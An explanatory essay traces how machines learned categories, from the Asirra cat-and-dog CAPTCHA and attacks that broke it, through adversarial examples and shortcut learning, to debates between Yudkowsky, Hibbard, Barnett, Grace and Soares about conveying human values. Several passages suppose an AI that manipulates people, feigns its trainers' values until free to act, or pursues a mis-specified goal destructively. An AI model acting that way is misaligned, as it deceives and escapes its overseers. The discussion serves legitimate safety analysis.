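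Let p be the program's chance of passing one 12-photograph challenge. Over many tries, it earns an average of 5p tokens per try and spends one whenever the bucket has any, so the bucket is non-empty on a fraction 5p of its tries. The program gets in only when it also answers correctly on one of those tries, which happens on p × 5p = 5p² of all tries. For random guessing, 5p² is 1 in 3.4 million, the figure in the patent application. For a program with 60% accuracy, it is 1 in 42,000. If the site takes the token before checking whether the bucket is empty, as in one version of the procedure, only four of the five tries count and the chance is 1 in 53,000. This is probably the source of the 1 in 54,000 figure, though the match is not exact.

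If this reconstruction is right, the published odds were only partly a claim about AI, because they depended on a rule about how many tries a visitor gets as well as on an opinion about machine vision.

### Beating the test with old methods

Less than six months after Asirra appeared, the security researcher Philippe Golle had built a classifier that was right 82.7% of the time. He used support vector machines, then the standard learning method, on features he designed by hand (Golle 2008, *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA*).

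For colour, Golle divided each photograph into a grid of cells and the range of possible colours into bands, then recorded only whether each cell contained any pixel in each band. This gave 77.1% accuracy after training on 8,000 photographs. It worked much better than the Asirra designers' method, which measured how much of each colour there was. Golle suggested that this was because a yes-or-no record does not depend on how large the animal appears in the picture. For texture, he collected tiles of 5 × 5 pixels and measured how closely each photograph matched each tile, which gave 80.4%. Colour and texture together gave 82.7%.

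At that accuracy, the chance of classifying twelve photographs in a row correctly is 10.3%, about fifty times what the designers had allowed for. Even with the token bucket, about one try in nineteen would succeed (5 × 0.103²). Golle thought that Asirra could still balance security and ease of use well with the right safeguards, and he did not call for Microsoft to withdraw it.

The claim about 60% is overturned, because Golle's work was not the significant advance that the experts had said was necessary. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues credit him with moving image recognition forward, at least for cats and dogs. But he invented no new kind of learning and needed no new kind of data, only 13,000 photographs that anyone could collect from the Asirra website. Recording colours as present or absent took some thought, but it was ordinary engineering.

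The experts were right that the photographs varied enormously, but wrong to infer that a program would have to cope with that variation. Recognising a cat in any pose is hard, but to choose correctly between two possible answers 83% of the time, a program needs only some measurable difference between the two sets of photographs. Cat pictures differ from dog pictures in many mundane ways.

File size alone gave a weak clue to whether an Asirra photograph showed a cat or a dog. The Madrid researchers wrote a rule that answered "dog" if the file was larger than 32,137 bytes and "cat" otherwise. It was right on 57.8% of 24,998 photographs, slightly better than the colour classifier that Asirra's designers had built. Without file size, using only other statistics of the file, such as how random its bytes looked, the researchers still got 56.9%.

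This also undermines the guarantee that somebody would benefit from every broken CAPTCHA. Von Ahn's group had ruled out tests that depend on a secret collection of data, because an attacker could beat them without improving AI. Asirra depended on such a collection. File sizes alone would not have broken it, since 0.578¹² is only about 1 in 720, but similar tricks completely defeated other tests. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021), a survey of twenty years of these tests, describes an attack on puzzles in which the visitor slides a piece into a picture. The attackers solved the puzzles by using JPEG compression to measure how smoothly the picture continued across the join, without learning anything new about vision.

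### A test that a bad model could pass

Vision researchers had the same problem with the collections of photographs they used to compare their programs. The neuroscientists Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) demonstrated it in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* with a model that they expected to be bad. The model copied only V1, the first stage of visual processing in the brain's cortex. It had 96 fixed filters, each responding to stripes of one width at one angle, and nothing to help it recognise an object that had moved, turned or come closer.

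The model was tested on Caltech 101, the standard image collection for comparing recognition programs. Random guessing scores under 1% on it, and the best published programs scored around 60%. The model scored 61% with 15 training examples per category and 67% with 30, as good as or better than five leading systems.

Either the simple model was a good theory of vision that everyone had overlooked, or Caltech 101 was a poor test. To find out, the researchers built a test that looked much easier, with only two categories, cars and planes. They rendered the images from three-dimensional computer models so that they could control each object's position, size and pose. As they increased the variation in these, the model's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Training it on fifteen times as many images barely helped.

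Pinto and colleagues attributed this to the way people compose photographs. The photographer decides where the object goes in the frame, and certain kinds of object tend to appear against certain backgrounds, so a program can score well by relying on these regularities. The researchers feared that the field was using such scores to guide its work and might be heading in the wrong direction.

Their warning also applies to Golle's 82.7%, since he trained and tested on photographs from the same source. A better test is to train on one collection and test on another, as Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues did in *Cats and Dogs* (2012). They collected 7,349 pictures of 37 breeds from other websites and trained a program to find an animal's face, using a template of edges joined to eight smaller templates by imaginary springs that let the parts shift. They used faces because the bodies of cats and dogs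 bend too much for this method. The program then classified 24,990 Asirra photographs that were new to it and was right 92.9% of the time, enough to pass the 12-photograph test on 42% of tries. Quirks of Asirra's files can't explain that result, though people had still designed the features by hand.

### From pixels to cats

Convolutional networks, the kind of model that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, are built from filters, as Pinto's model was. A filter is a small grid of weights. One example has three rows, each holding the weights −1, 0 and 1. To apply it to a patch of nine pixels, the network multiplies the brightness of each pixel by the matching weight and adds up the results. If the patch is evenly lit, the sum is zero. If the left and middle columns have brightness 10 and the right column has 200, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. A large sum indicates a vertical edge, dark on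 the left and light on the right.

The network slides the filter over the whole photograph and records the result at each position, producing a map of where such edges are. It sets negative results to zero. At some layers it then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, a step called pooling, so it can still detect an edge if the cat is a few pixels further left. Pinto's model had no equivalent of pooling.

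The second layer's filters do the same sums on the maps from the first layer. A filter that gives weight to a rising edge on the left and a falling edge on the right will respond to a peak, which might be the tip of an ear. Each further layer combines results from a wider area of the picture, and the last layer turns these results into a score for each category. Training adjusts the weights in all the layers together, so when the network mistakes a cat for a dog, training changes the ear detector as well as the final scoring. Golle chose his tiles himself, and his program learned only how much each one should count.

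AlexNet's first layer also has 96 filters, and after training many of them resembled the striped ones that Pinto and colleagues had written by hand. So its advantage over their model must come from the layers above. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton checked this by removing layers, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points for each middle layer they removed. The contest was also harder than telling cats from dogs, since its 1,000 categories included more than a hundred breeds of dog.

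Soon afterwards, the contest site Kaggle published 25,000 of Asirra's photographs with labels and asked entrants to classify 12,500 more. Pierre Sermanet won with a convolutional network, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014). Machine Learning Mastery's *Develop a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Step-by-Step to Classify Photographs* reports that his network was 98.914% accurate on 70% of the test photographs. The runner-up seems to have used features from another such network.

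| Program | Right per photograph | Chance of passing 12 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 1 in 4,096 |
| File size alone (Hernandez-Castro and colleagues) | 57.8% | 1 in 720 |
| Level that the Asirra designers thought difficult to beat | 60% | 1 in 459 |
| Colour and texture (Golle) | 82.7% | 10.3% |
| Face templates (Parkhi and colleagues) | 92.9% | 42% |
| Convolutional network (Sermanet) | 98.9% | 88% |

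The designers would have been right if they had chosen a higher number and written that 98% would be difficult without a significant advance. No hand-designed program in the table comes near that figure. The one program that passed it came out of the breakthrough of 2012, after which the claim would no longer have applied.

The advance also made the task quick. Microsoft's *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition* describes how the company, which had built Asirra, later ran the 25,000 photographs through a deep network in under 23 minutes to extract features from each. A simple classifier then trained on three-quarters of the results in 36 seconds and was 98.89% accurate on the rest, though Microsoft had chosen this test set itself.

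### A cat detector without labels

All of these programs needed people to label which photographs showed cats. In 2012 a group at Google led by Quoc Le and Andrew Ng trained a large network without such labels, using ten million still images from YouTube videos. The network learned to compress each image into a smaller set of numbers from which it could rebuild the original. Training took three days on 1,000 computers. The researchers then searched the network for units that responded to particular things, and found one that responded most strongly to cats' faces and others that responded to human faces and bodies.

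The cat unit became famous, but it was a weak detector. On its own, it separated cat pictures from others with about 75% accuracy, on a test where always answering "not a cat" would have scored about 65%. The researchers also needed labelled pictures to find the unit, because training had not attached a name to it. The result still counts against the pessimistic view that a machine can only have the categories people give it. Cats are common on YouTube, so a unit that responded to them was of some use to a network trained to describe its images compactly.

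### Pictures made to fool a network

AI can therefore now recognise ordinary objects in ordinary photographs, but deliberately altered pictures can fool it. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, including Sutskever, showed that changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make AlexNet misidentify the object. For example, it labelled an altered school bus an ostrich.

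An attacker holds the network's weights fixed and works out which way to change each pixel to increase the error, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Tiny changes are enough because there are so many of them. Suppose a program multiplies 150,000 pixel values by weights of 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by one step of brightness out of 255, in whichever direction raises the score, the total increase is 150,000 × 0.001 = 150. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.4. This is why networks that cope well with grainy photographs can still fail on a picture that looks perfect. Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but much of the effect carries over.

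The usual defence, adding altered pictures to the training data, works only in part. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small photographs in ten categories, the best programs make almost no mistakes on unaltered pictures. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) raised the best score on altered pictures to 74%. They estimated that people would score about 90%, because some of the changes allowed in this test make one object look like another. By that estimate, the gap between people and machines was about 16 percentage points, compared with 26 if people made no mistakes.

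### Counting stripes

Vision-language models, which are large language models that also accept images, turned out to have trouble with simple drawings. The experts in the 2007 poll had no reason to expect this, since they thought the variety of the real world made vision difficult. In 2024 Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues showed four leading models simple drawings and asked whether two circles overlapped, how many times two lines crossed, or how many rings there were in a figure like the Olympic logo. The models answered fewer than 60% of the questions correctly on average, while the researchers expected people to answer all of them correctly.

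An Vo and colleagues (2025) then found a case that closely fits Pinto's warning. They altered familiar pictures, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal, and asked models to count the stripes or legs. The models were right every time on the unaltered pictures but about 17% of the time on the altered ones, where they usually gave the number from the familiar version. A model can answer "three stripes" by counting them or by knowing the brand, and results on real logos alone don't show which it did, just as scores on Caltech 101 didn't distinguish a model of vision from a set of 96 stripe filters.

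Both sets of scores come from models that have since been replaced several times, so they show only what models could not do in 2024 and 2025. Rerunning the test with the same pictures would not settle how well the models of December 2026 count, because the pictures and their answers have been public long enough that they may be in the training data. A fair test needs new drawings, including some in which the familiar answer is wrong.

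## Learning a concept that nobody has defined

People who label photographs of cats and dogs rarely disagree. Early writers on AI safety worried about harder categories, such as happiness and goodness, which have no generally accepted definition and which people dispute in unusual cases. The best-known exchange about whether a machine could learn such a category from examples began with a magazine column in 2001.

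### Reading happiness in faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and far more intelligent ones soon after. He wanted such machines to be safe but didn't trust laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots. He argued that laws are ambiguous, and that constraining a machine with them would fail just as building intelligence out of an expert system's rules had failed. He proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more capable machines as their emotions, so that human happiness would reward them.

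Short quotations of Hibbard leave out his cautions. He warned against reducing the values to one number such as average happiness, because a machine might raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any interests of their own. The recognition step did not look far-fetched either, leaving aside whether faces reveal feelings at all. The University of Cambridge's *Mind-reading machines* describes an early system that correctly judged people's mental states from video clips 90% of the time for actors and 65% for everyone else.

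In a draft chapter he circulated in 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of advanced AI, asked whether a machine with Hibbard's values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied on a mailing list that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser better than any human, which smiley faces would not fool. He said Yudkowsky should not assume an implementation that failed at distinctions "trivial to current humans". Hibbard had also revised his plan in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what happiness looks like, guided by the agreement of the people it recognised, because he thought this would be safer in a changing world.

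### Counting the ways to sort a picture

In *Magical Categories*, a blog post from August 2008, Yudkowsky argued that it is trivial for a program to tell that two photographs differ, because it only has to compare the pixels. Deciding whether a new photograph belongs under "smile" is a different kind of problem, since nothing in the image marks it as a positive example.

He then counted the possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each black or white, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. He treated a concept as a way of sorting every image into "yes" or "no", which gives 2^(2^65,536) concepts. As with the melons, labels alone don't determine the answers for unlabelled cases, so a learner with no other guidance would need all 2^65,536 labels to identify one concept.

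Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a short list of labelled items. The training set has three smiles labelled "yes", and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car labelled "no". The machine must then classify eleven new items: a smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to label the new items, all consistent with the training labels. One labels only the smile "yes", and another also labels the molecular smiley faces "yes". The rules "a person with an upturned mouth" and "anything with an upturned mouth" would give the same label to every training item and differ only on the molecular smiley faces.

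People reject the molecular smiley face at once. Yudkowsky thinks this is because they know what they want the machine to bring about, and the training labels don't contain that knowledge. Someone with a different goal, such as sorting paintings, might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint.

The essay contains four claims that deserve separate verdicts:

1. An astronomical number of concepts fit any realistic set of examples.
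2. What a learner does with new cases therefore depends on its inductive bias.
3. The bias of practical learners will probably miss what people mean.
4. Examples labelled by people cannot convey a category like "good".

The arithmetic is correct, and so is the claim that learning depends on inductive bias, which follows from the no-free-lunch theorem. Hibbard's reply did not address this dependence. A recogniser agrees with people about new cases only if its bias suits them, and he gave no reason to expect such a bias. Yudkowsky's other two claims, about what real machines do, have held up less well.

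### The same count applied to addition

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an AI Optimists essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, tests this style of reasoning on a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. The essay was written against a similar argument that AI systems will probably deceive their trainers. There are 100 million possible addition problems and 19,999 possible sums, and the network is trained on 992 of the problems. A function drawn at random from all those that fit the 992 would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right on any new problem. Trained networks do learn to add numbers they have not seen, so training does not resemble a random draw from the functions that fit.

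Neural networks can represent functions that fit their training data but fail on new examples, so their ability to generalise can't be explained by an inability to represent such functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that shows this. The researchers rewarded networks for failing on new examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on other data, where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though bad settings of the weights lay close by.

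Some readers of the essay replied that it counts the wrong thing. Training searches over weights, and many settings of the weights can compute the same function. Suppose a program is a string of ten bits, a simple rule takes three bits to write, a complicated one takes nine, and any leftover bits do nothing. Then 2⁷ = 128 strings give the simple rule and only two give the complicated one, so a random string is 64 times as likely to produce the simple rule. On this view, learners should tend to find simple patterns because more programs produce them.

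The choice of what to count can change the answer. A post of May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, uses an old puzzle about the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability is 1/3 if one picks two points on the rim, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint anywhere in the disc. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the procedure, and for a network the procedure is training. The post still gives a count some weight as evidence, but less the further it is from how training works.

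A formula that Wilson uses shows how a learner can cope with an enormous range of possible rules. It holds with probability 1 − δ:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples and P is the weight that the learner's rule had before training, when simpler rules get more weight. The formula does not include the number of possible rules. If a rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, P can be 2^−1,000. With 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, the last term is then about 0.06, so the error on new cases will be at most six percentage points higher than in training. Wilson reports that researchers have obtained informative guarantees of this kind for models with billions of parameters, by compressing the model and using the file size as the length of its description.

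The formula assumes the new cases come from the same source as the training examples. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that if the two sources differ even slightly, there is "no statistical guarantee from past success to future success".

### Tanks, X-rays and coins

Yudkowsky's illustration was a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it on other pictures. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky said that he had never found an original source and that the story "might or might not be fact".

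The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of versions, which differ on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or the way the film was developed. Laveen Kanal and a colleague did build a tank recogniser for aerial photographs in the early 1960s, and by Kanal's account it worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that after a talk in that period he had suggested that a network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No one has found evidence that anyone confirmed his suggestion. According to the essay, people who repeated his objection may have gradually turned it into a result.

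The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart helped spread the story in 1992 and drew a stronger conclusion from it than Yudkowsky did. They wrote that a network must share the human brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialisation to generalise as people do. AlexNet had none of these and still put new photographs into the categories people would choose, so the claim does not hold for everyday objects.

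A learner has picked up a shortcut when it relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in training, and fails when the cue no longer does. A popular example is a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. It existed, but its makers trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would spot the fault.

There are real cases too. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. They could also tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, which helps predict pneumonia if one hospital has many more pneumonia patients than another. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right and ignored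 the coin when they moved it. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of training levels fixed the problem. One reply to Belrose and Pope points out that a huge number of odd rules would also have fitted those few extra levels, but the program still learned the intended one.

Simplicity helps to explain both the failures and the easy repair. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learner as if it were trying to describe the correct labels in as few bits as possible. It pays once to describe its rule, and then pays a little for every example that the rule predicts poorly. Their illustration is a classifier that sorts water birds from land birds, where water birds usually appear in front of water. With invented numbers, the trade-off could look like this:

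| Rule | Bits to describe the rule | Bits wasted per photograph | Cheapest with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for water in the background | 100 | 0.3 | Fewer than 4,500 photographs |
| Look at the bird | 1,000 | 0.1 | 4,500 to 180,000 |
| Look at the bird and at every clue to where the photograph was taken | 10,000 | 0.05 | More than 180,000 |

A learner given few photographs relies on the background. More photographs make it worth learning what the bird looks like, and a very large number can make it worth learning fragile clues as well, which may fail in a new place. Marty and colleagues tested the theory by adding misleading colours and watermarks to handwritten digits. As the amount of data grew, networks switched between cues in the order the theory predicted. More data from the same source therefore does not reliably prevent shortcuts, whereas more varied data makes them less useful.

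Yudkowsky wrote only that inductive bias "may not match what the user has in mind". That is still true, and the X-ray networks are an example. But the broader expectation that practical learners will usually miss what people mean has proved wrong for ordinary categories. Many specialists shared that expectation in 2008, because textbooks of the time taught that a model with more adjustable numbers than examples would generalise badly.

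### A chess player made from won and lost games

Yudkowsky mocked the belief that a neural network would simply learn any category. He asked why not train one on winning and losing sequences of chess moves, so that it could generate winning ones. People in the 1950s thought AI might be that simple, he wrote, "but this turned out not to be the case".

That was a fair account of chess programs in 2008, which relied on searching through possible continuations. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned from 44 million games against itself. Part of its network learned from the results to predict who would win from a given position. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues measured how well such networks play without searching. They also trained their own transformer, the type of network that large language models use.

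| Program | What it learned from | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Chess puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, forecasts only | Results of its own games | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Results of its own games | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | Another program's verdicts on 15.3 billion moves | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Text | No | Not entered | 66.5% |
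| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds a position | Verdicts of an earlier version | Yes | 2,935 | 100% |

The transformer reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. The network is still an imperfect counterexample to Yudkowsky's remark, because it was trained to imitate the chess program Stockfish, which judges moves by searching. It therefore learned to reproduce the results of a search, not what distinguishes a won game from a lost one.

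AlphaZero without search comes closer to what he mocked, though it had used search to choose the moves in its training games. It was 307 points below the transformer and would be expected to score about 15% against it.

The closest match is a network trained only on written game records. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) describes how the language model GPT-2 learned to produce plausible moves after being fine-tuned on such records, and *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) lists other networks trained only on move histories. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model, earned a rating of 1,755 against other programs on the same website.

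The remark is overturned, since neural networks can learn to play chess from records of games. The best programs, including Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, still search through possible moves as well. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero.

The success of chess networks counts against the essay's expectation that a learner will miss the intended category, because "a winning position" is a subtle concept and the networks learned it well. It provides little evidence about whether a network could learn "good", because the rules of chess automatically give the correct label for every finished game, and no such rules exist for moral questions.

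### Concepts found inside networks

A network could play chess well in a way that no chess player would recognise. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked inside a version of Leela. They trained simpler layers, with only a few units active at a time, to reproduce what the network's own layers compute. When a unit seemed to have a meaning, they wrote a rule for it in chess terms and checked the rule against up to 1,000 of the unit's activations.

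One unit responded to all of the opponent's knights and to nothing else. Another responded to squares where the opponent's queen threatened mate in one. 67% of its responses were correct, but it caught only 10% of such squares, partly because the network divides what people regard as one concept among several narrower units. Three chess players rated how consistently each unit responded to the same thing, without knowing which kind of unit it was. The units in the layers that replaced ordinary neurons averaged 4.15 out of 5, against 2.05 for the neurons themselves. The description of the board that Leela receives already identifies every piece, so the knight unit is unsurprising. But nobody had labelled mating threats for Leela, which learned by playing against itself.

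The published list covers only units that the researchers could interpret, so other parts of the network may not match any concept people have named. The concepts also fail at times. In one position where White could checkmate in one move, the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and preferred another. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to the network overvaluing a pawn's role in defence.

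In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that as networks become more capable, their learned representations grow more alike, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text, because both are modelling the same world. By contrast, if inductive bias were arbitrary, separately trained networks ought to divide up the world differently.

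One test compares how an image network and a text network represent captioned photographs. For each photograph, the researcher finds the ten others that the image network represents most similarly and the ten whose captions the text network represents most similarly, then counts how many photographs appear in both lists. With 1,001 photographs, the lists from two unrelated networks would overlap by 1% on average, because each list contains 10 of the 1,000 other photographs.

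Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that several other measures, which compare the whole layout of the items at once, rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. They shuffled the pairing of photographs and captions to find the score expected by chance, and corrected for it. Most of the apparent convergence in overall layout disappeared, but the networks still agreed on which items were near neighbours.

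Later work disputes how much was lost. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length. The networks increasingly agreed on which items the tree joined, though much less on the distances between them, so convergence extends beyond close neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that Gröger's correction may have removed the signs of overall convergence, so whether the networks converge overall remains open.

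Some of the similarity between networks comes from their shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found that untrained ones scored 0.864 on a standard measure of similarity, against 0.612 for trained ones. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure, among others, is inflated, so the numbers are hard to interpret in either direction. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues, more fundamentally, that similar internal structure does not establish that two networks represent the same thing. Two networks might agree perfectly and both classify molecular smiley faces as smiles. Convergence is evidence that the bias of networks is not arbitrary, but it takes a separate test, such as the one on chess concepts, to tell whether that bias matches human categories.

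### From labelled photographs to written arguments

Yudkowsky's strongest argument about "good" was that training data can lack the information needed to learn the concept. He used the case of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to end the treatment that kept her alive. If a machine learned to tell life from death using pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece, the considerations that people raised about Schiavo would have no effect on the labels, because nobody then was on life support. They would "cast no shadow on the training data", as Yudkowsky put it, and no learner could recover them, whatever its inductive bias.

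This argument still holds for labelled pictures, but Yudkowsky extended it to any training data that people could give a machine in its "childhood". He assumed, as Hibbard had in his first proposal, that people would teach machines a value by sorting examples into yes and no. Large language models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote for one another. That text includes court rulings, newspaper columns and philosophy papers about Schiavo, and to predict them well a model has to pick up the considerations they discuss, such as what she would have wanted and who had the right to decide. A page of argument carries far more information than a yes-or-no label, which carries at most one bit, and much of that page concerns the borderline cases that a set of photographs leaves out.

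Yudkowsky had written that a solution would have to step outside "induction on human-labeled training data". Training a model to predict text literally meets that condition because nobody labels the text, but it is still induction from what people have produced. The claim that training data cannot convey the relevant considerations has proved wrong for hard cases that people have already argued over at length. This does not settle whether a machine would act on those considerations.

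One reader of the essay put the molecular smiley face case to a language model and reported that it gave the answer people would give. The case is now poor evidence, because the essay had been on the web since 2008 and the model may well have read it. A fairer test would use cases that nobody has written about.

Yudkowsky also argued that people have not imagined most of the borderline cases the future will bring, and would have to argue them out from the beginning. A language model has been trained on text showing how such arguments usually go, which may help it with a new one. But before people have had the argument, they have no agreed answer to compare with the model's, so they cannot tell from its answer whether it has learned "good" or only what people have so far written about it.

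## Recognising what people want and acting on it

A machine that has learned what people mean by "good" may still not act on it. Since 2022, writers on AI safety have argued about whether Yudkowsky was making that point in 2008 or predicting that machines would fail to learn the category. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, and the researcher Matthew Barnett argue that AI has turned out to be good at learning what Yudkowsky thought would be very hard to convey to it. Yudkowsky and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, reply that the hard part was always getting a machine to care about what it knows.

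### What the essay of 2008 supports

Each side can quote the end of the essay. Yudkowsky wrote that a novice sees the task as "coercing an AI to make it do what you want", whereas "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". By Friendly AI he meant AI that is safe and good for people, and by communication he meant conveying categories such as "good", which no training data available during the machine's "childhood" could fully define. This passage favours the critics, because if the problem is conveying such categories, a machine that has learned them has solved much of it.

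In the next paragraph Yudkowsky supposed that Hibbard had conveyed exactly which facial expressions count as smiles. The machine would behave well while it was weak and could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies. Yudkowsky's defenders can cite this passage, since the machine has learned the category perfectly and the result is still a disaster. But the machine does pursue the goal Hibbard taught it. People want more than smiles, so the passage is about giving a machine the wrong goal.

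The discussion below the essay gives the defenders better evidence that Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to understand human values. He wrote there that one with the wrong goals would still build highly accurate models of how people reason about morality, because it could use them to manipulate people.

The word "childhood" helps reconcile these passages. Yudkowsky thought people would have to convey their values while the machine was still weaker than them, because they could not correct it afterwards. He expected a good grasp of human values to come later. Language models reversed that order by discussing moral questions sensibly while their developers could still retrain them at will. Bensinger has conceded part of this. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes him as saying that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle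 language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at science in general.

The 2008 text therefore supports the critics' account of what Yudkowsky named as the main problem, and the defenders' account of what he thought a superintelligence would know.

### Understanding, specifying and caring

Barnett's argument is narrower than the one his opponents usually answer. He agrees that MIRI never expected advanced AI to lack an understanding of human values. He is writing about value identification, MIRI's term for a step between understanding human values and caring about them, which is to produce a function that people can consult to learn how good or bad any outcome is. A machine that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent, whereas one that reliably answers questions about them gives people something they could build into another system as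 its goal.

Barnett shows that MIRI's writers did treat this step as hard. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI. Barnett replies that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, generally did what people meant and judged outcomes nearly as well as an ordinary person. He concludes that value identification was easier than MIRI had suggested, though not completely solved.

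Yudkowsky answered that predicting what people will approve of had always been the easy part, and that progress on it should not make anyone much more hopeful. He compared it to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences, which is harder than getting it into the machine's predictions. MIRI's technical agenda had made a similar point by noting that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

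Another reply to Barnett was that a program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, which takes very little code and solves nothing. Barnett's supporters answered that a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision being made, whereas a language model can be part of the system making it.

Soares accepted that models could answer moral dilemmas about as well as people. He said the hard part was finding goals that remain good when a very capable system pursues them, which ordinary people cannot write down either. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares proposed a test. Developers would train a model only on text written before 1990, or remove everything his own community had written from the training data, and then ask the model what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted that upcoming models would come up with the idea of having the machine pursue what people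 would want after careful reflection, instead of a list of goals. The test is fair in principle because the model cannot have copied the idea. Passing would show only that the model could think of a good goal, and Soares regarded the test as an indirect measure.

Barnett has the better case on the historical question, since MIRI did list specification among the hard problems. In his answer, Soares raises the separate question of whether a function that judges ordinary cases well is safe to use as a target.

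### A typical face and the most face-like image

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used generated pictures of faces to question another of Yudkowsky's arguments, that human value is "fragile". He had argued that leaving a single component out of a machine's goals, such as people's dislike of boredom, could produce a worthless future. Grace replied that a face without a nose also stops looking like a face, yet programs trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out the dislike of boredom, but a system that learns from a great deal of data makes smaller errors, spread over many details.

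Grace added that small errors may not matter much. People's values differ, and one person might reach different values depending on how they reflected. If a machine's values fall within that range, its rule need not be worse than rule by another human. Grace said the gap between the machine's values and people's could grow too large if the machine has too few training examples, or if it pretends to share its trainers' values until it is free to act. Grace wrote that nobody knows how close is close enough.

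Soares replied that he would be impressed when the image that a machine rates as *most* face-like looked human. This differs from generating a face, because a generator produces a typical example, much like the images it was trained on. A face detector gives any image a score, and a search for the highest score will consider images very unlike the photographs the detector was trained on.

Suppose a simple detector divides an image into 100 patches and adds a point for every patch that looks like an eye. This works quite well on ordinary photographs, because a face scores 2 and a landscape scores 0. But an image with an eye in every patch scores 100, and no training photograph corrected this error. Real detectors are much better, but they have a similar weakness. The altered photographs that fooled AlexNet came from the same kind of search.

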